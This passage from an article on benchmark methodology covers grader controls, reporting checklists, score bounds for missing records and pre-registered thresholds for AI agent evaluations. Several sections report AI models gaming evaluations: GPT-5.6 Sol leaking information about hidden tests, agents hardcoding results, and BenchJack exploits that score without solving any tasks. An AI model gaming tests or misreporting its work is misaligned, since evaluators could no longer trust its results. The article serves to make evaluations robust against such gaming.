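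We can test both positions on a hypothetical system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). In it, the developer claims that the model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack on its own, because it passed none of 25 test tasks. If that is all the card reports, Firestone's objection holds, because the grader, the tools or the scaffold could have caused the failures. The upper limit of 11.3% for 0 of 25 applies only to the pass rate, so it doesn't rule out those causes.

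Suppose the developer has also made several checks. The reference solutions pass all 25 tasks. Security experts limited to the model's tools complete 22. When the developer supplies the difficult step, the model completes 24. A copy of the model trained on similar tasks still passes none, even with ten attempts per task on each of three scaffolds. The transcripts show that the copy keeps failing at the step the developer supplied in the control.

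The case that the model can't carry out these attacks is now much stronger, and anyone who argues that it has a hidden ability should be able to name a constraint that the developer has left in place. If the 25 tasks are a fair sample of these attacks and the grader accepts nearly all correct attempts, the model can probably succeed on no more than about 11% of such attacks, even with 30 attempts at each. That could still be far too high, depending on how much harm a successful attack would do.

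The result covers only the model acting alone, and a person working with it might supply the missing step. This is a serious concern because the model completed 24 of 25 tasks in the control condition, where it was given that step. The margin of safety would be larger if the model had also failed on much easier tasks.

The developer's three scaffolds may also not include the best one. On CORE-Bench, changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points about a week after the leaderboard team published its first result for the model. In the two-hop experiments, extra training failed to bring out an ability that appeared when the researchers changed the source of one fact. A developer who claims that a model can't do a task should therefore report the scaffolds, training and number of attempts used, and test the model again when better methods appear.

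## Reporting controls and the claims they support

"All controls passed" tells a reader very little, because it leaves out which faults the controls could have found. For each control, an evaluator should publish:

- what ran, and whether it used the model's tools or went straight to the grader
- the fault it targets
- the result expected in advance
- the number of runs and the result for each task
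- the date and the versions of the harness, grader and containers
- every unexpected result, with its cause and the repair
- whether the controls ran again after the repair

The date matters because tasks can break after release. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld no longer worked because live websites had changed.

Repairs are most useful to readers when the evaluator publishes scores from before and after. Zhu and colleagues did this for CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One kind of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader counted the attack as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran the command. The two sets of scores showed that this error had inflated results by 32.5 percentage points, so anyone who had quoted an older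 score could see how far off it might be.

Control results belong in their own table, because in a shared ranking the reference answers would look like the best system and the shortcut strategies like weak ones. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for analyzing public data from the web, has a separate group of rows for "scorer and shortcut controls". The reference answers score 1.0000 both overall and in the worst subgroup, so the average isn't hiding a bad category. Strategies that use no source evidence score up to 0.1715, so a model has to score well above that for its result to count as evidence that it used the sources.

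### A sample control table

Suppose a benchmark has 89 tasks like the orders.csv task. The evaluator runs four controls, finds that one fails, repairs the grader and runs all four again.

| Control | Fault it targets | Expected | Grader 1.0, 89 tasks | Grader 1.1, 88 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution, sent through the model's tools, three runs | Broken tool or container; grader that rejects everything | all pass | 267 of 267 pass | 264 of 264 pass |
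| Do-nothing agent that ends its session normally, one run | Credit for no work | none pass | 0 of 89 pass | 0 of 88 pass |
| Alternative correct answer with rows in a different order, one run | Grader that accepts only one form | all pass | 89 of 89 pass | 88 of 88 pass |
| Plausible wrong answer that fixes the bad row and damages another, one run | Grader that checks too little | none pass | **4 of 89 pass** | 0 of 88 pass |

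A note under the table should explain why the wrong answer passed on tasks 12, 37, 58 and 71. In the first three, the test checked only the row with the original error, so the evaluator extended the check to every row. In task 71, the instructions didn't specify which of two conflicting records was correct, and the test accepted either. A stricter test would have been unfair, so the evaluator removed the task.

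The original failure stays in the table because readers who saw only the last column wouldn't know that scores from grader 1.0 may include false passes.

The models' results go in a second table:

| Model | Grader 1.0, 89 tasks | Grader 1.1, 88 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 46 (51.7%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| B | 40 (44.9%) | 39 (44.3%) |
| C | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Model A lost two false passes and its pass on the removed task, while Model B lost only its pass on the removed task. Reporting both columns also protects the evaluator from suspicion of removing a task to help one model. The repair changed only the test scripts, so the evaluator could regrade the models' saved files. If the repair had changed the instructions, the models would have had to attempt the affected tasks again.

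### Strong and supported claims

Suppose the evaluator also gives Model C a matched control, in which the instructions state the correction to make, and Model C passes 87 of 88 tasks (98.9%). This result belongs with the controls, even though a model produced it, because listing it next to Model A's 48.9% would make Model C look like the better model.

| Result | Too strong | Supported |
|---|---|---|
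| Reference solution passes 88 of 88 tasks in each of three runs | "The grader is accurate and every task is fair." | "On every task, grader 1.1 accepts at least one correct answer sent through the model's tools." |
| Do-nothing agent passes 0 of 88 | "No agent can score without doing the work." | "An agent that changes nothing and ends its session normally gets no credit." |
| Model C passes 87 of 88 matched controls | "Model C can find and repair errors in business records." | "Model C can make a correction that the instructions spell out, so problems with the tools or file format probably explain few of its failures on the original tasks." |
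| Model C passes 0 of 88 original tasks | "Model C is unable to do this work." | "Model C passed none of the 88 tasks with one scaffold and one attempt at each. If these are a random sample of such tasks, its pass rate in this setup is probably below 3.3%." |

The supported claims are longer because they include the conditions of the run. People tend to drop those conditions when they shorten a result for an abstract or a headline, so it helps to write the short version of each claim at the same time as the table.

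Another way to limit claims is to label each result by a fixed rule. *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a study of how audits of benchmarks go wrong, calls a result "confirmatory" only if it passes six checks. A result that passes the earlier checks is labeled "scorer-unvalidated" if nobody has validated the scorer against a reference or human labels. If one of the last two checks is still only a proposal, the result is labeled "exploratory". The rules apply in a set order and the first that fits determines the label, so an author can't choose the most flattering one. Because a single label can hide a second problem, the paper describes any other problems in its text.

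### Two checklists for benchmark developers

The reporting section of Zhu and colleagues' 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist has 13 items, which cover openness, known flaws and the interpretation of results. One item in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* is "Reports results of trivial agents (e.g., one that does nothing)."

The Agent-Eval Checklist, which Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack in 2026, has 30 yes-or-no items for developers to check before release. Most are about security, such as whether the grader runs outside the agent's container. The last two call for a hostile code review of the scoring functions and an attack on the whole evaluation, from task setup to scoring.

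| Practice | Reporting part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Agent-Eval Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | publish its results | run it on every task |
| Reference solution | not included | not included |
| Wrong answers that must fail | not included | include them in the scorer's tests |
| Attack on the whole evaluation | not included | included |
| Confidence intervals | included | not included |
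| Effect of known flaws | describe and measure it | not included |
| Controls rerun after repairs | not included | not included |

The two complement each other for the do-nothing agent, since one covers publishing the result and the other covers running the test on every task. Neither calls for developers to publish a reference run. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist does include an automatic solver for every task, but under task validity, so a developer can meet that item without reporting how often the solver passed or which version of the grader scored it.

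One item in the Agent-Eval Checklist is too strict as written because it counts a task as flawed whenever an empty response scores above zero, even if the agent should change nothing. As with τ-bench's refund requests, developers can keep such tasks if they score them separately.

None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met every reporting item, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. SWE-Lancer, BIRD, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, τ-bench, MLE-bench and WebArena scored zero for reporting the results of trivial agents. One extra row in τ-bench's results would have shown the do-nothing agent's high score on the airline tasks.

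Checklist results can also be falsely reassuring. Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full credit for having no exploitable vulnerabilities, but BenchJack later got a nearly perfect score on it without solving any tasks. It is more accurate to report that a search found no vulnerabilities than that none exist, and the report should describe the search.

### What benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) measures how much benchmark papers disclose about their own runs. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began the study after finding two reports in which the same model's scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points. The reports used different scaffolds, and the official scaffold had also changed in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

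One study scored eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on older static benchmarks, such as sets of exam questions. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in five fields: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and a breakdown of failures. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones.

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models. None gave the container's digest, a code computed from its exact contents, which is needed to identify the container fully. Some papers gave only a name and tag, but a developer can later attach the same tag to different contents.

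These averages are rough because one person scored every paper in a single pass, and some of the scores were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness because it describes a way of running models but no agent scaffold. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that another auditor might reasonably have marked the field as not applicable, which would have raised that paper's average by a quarter.

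They also stress that how much a paper discloses doesn't determine whether its result is correct. A paper can fully describe a faulty grader, and a result may be correct even if the paper omits its settings. None of the five fields covers control conditions, so a paper could score 1.0 without having run any. Disclosure does let other people repeat the run and add controls.

### Records with missing evidence

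Sometimes an evaluator can't tell whether an attempt succeeded because part of its record is missing. Gao and Zhou's *Can agent benchmarks support their scores?* (2026), as Chen describes it, handles this by labeling each record as a pass, a fail or unknown. If P of N records pass and U are unknown, the score lies between two bounds:

[P/N, (P + U)/N]

Counting every unknown as a failure gives the lower bound, and counting them all as passes gives the upper bound. If 210 of 300 records pass, 60 fail and 30 are unknown, the score is between 70% and 80%. Dropping the unknowns would give 210 of 270, or 77.8%, but that assumes the missing records passed as often as the others. If records go missing mainly when an agent crashes, the true figure is probably close to 70%.

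The width of the range is U/N, so unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't narrow with more tasks if the same share of records goes missing.

Gao and Zhou audited 300 records from the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Only one lacked evidence of the final state, which can change the score by at most a third of a point. Chen reports 24 records, possibly including that one, in which the grader's reward disagreed with the recorded actions. If an evaluator treated all of these as unknown too, the range of possible scores could be as wide as 8.3 points. The bounds therefore depend on which problems the evaluator counts as missing evidence, and the evaluator has to publish that rule.

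*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) rates online shops on how well AI shopping agents can use them. If an agent can't open a page, the shop fails the accessibility test for that page, but the results of tests on the page's contents are treated as unknown. In one assessment, 90% of the tests had a definite result and the score was between 45 and 55. The benchmark always reports the score's bounds and the share of tests with a definite result, and it doesn't rank a shop when that share is low.

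Crashes in agent evaluations need a similar rule. An attempt counts as a failure if the agent filled the disk and crashed its container, but its result is unknown if the hosting company lost power. The Agent-Eval Checklist warns against silently dropping crashed tasks from the total, which would raise the score of an agent that crashes on the hardest tasks.

### Scores that depend on how cheating counts

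An evaluator with complete records may still be unsure how to count them. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR calculated it in three ways:

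| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model succeeds within the rules, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can get a passing grade by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

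The choice of treatment changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the top of the first interval is only 8 times the bottom. Reporting only the first row would have greatly understated the uncertainty. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, which is relevant to judging its independence.

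All three figures depend on METR detecting the cheating. The detector therefore needs its own controls, especially when an evaluator reports no cheating. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to improve published scientific models. In a pilot, agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by hardcoding results. After the researchers redesigned the procedure, auditing agents flagged no runs.

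The researchers tested the auditors on the known cheating cases from the pilot. Auditors from three model families flagged every case, and human reviewers agreed with their verdicts on a sample of clean runs. This makes it unlikely that the auditors pass everything, though they could still miss a kind of cheating that didn't occur in the pilot.

### Setting thresholds before the run

An evaluator who planned only for a "near-perfect" control score can decide afterward that 80 of 88 is close enough. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a threshold in advance, based on the claim they intend to make. By the earlier formula for matched controls, a control score of q leaves a range of 1 − q for the model's success rate at the difficult step. To keep that range within 5 percentage points, the control score has to be at least 95%, or 84 of 88 tasks.

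The plan should also specify what happens if a control fails. The evaluator might commit to repairing the grader and rerunning everything, or to publishing the scores without a claim about capability. Deciding this before running any model removes the temptation to be more forgiving when the scores look good.

In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (August 2026), Panossian tested whether two GPT models write more similar programs when a theory comes as explicit instructions instead of ordinary prose. Before the experiment, Panossian registered the controls, 27 criteria for success and the wording of the claims that each outcome would permit. Independent services timestamped the document, and a public source of random numbers then determined how the formats were assigned, so readers can verify that the plan came first.

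The study had two stages, each analyzed in two ways, and the registered rule required every criterion to be met in both analyses of both stages. Only 19 of the 108 evaluations passed. One measure in the second stage improved, and in one analysis the improvement remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the other analysis, the effect was about a tenth as large and fell below the registered minimum. Without a fixed rule, an author could have based the paper on the favorable analysis. Panossian reported the improvement, but the verdict remained "not supported".

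Each stage also had 13 validity checks, separate from the criteria for success. The second stage failed the check that required every run to finish on the first attempt. Three runs had to be repeated because a program that verifies the timestamp files took too long. Panossian reported the failure and explained why it didn't affect the data, which all passed their own checks. The explanation is credible because it identifies the three runs and the cause, and because the study found no effect, so Panossian had no positive result to protect.

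Registration shows only that the thresholds were set before the results. An evaluator can still register a control that is too weak to find anything, or one so strict that a harmless delay counts as a failure. Evaluators can correct a registered plan as long as readers can see the corrections. When events made three statements in Panossian's registered plan false, he left the original text unchanged and published the corrections beside it.
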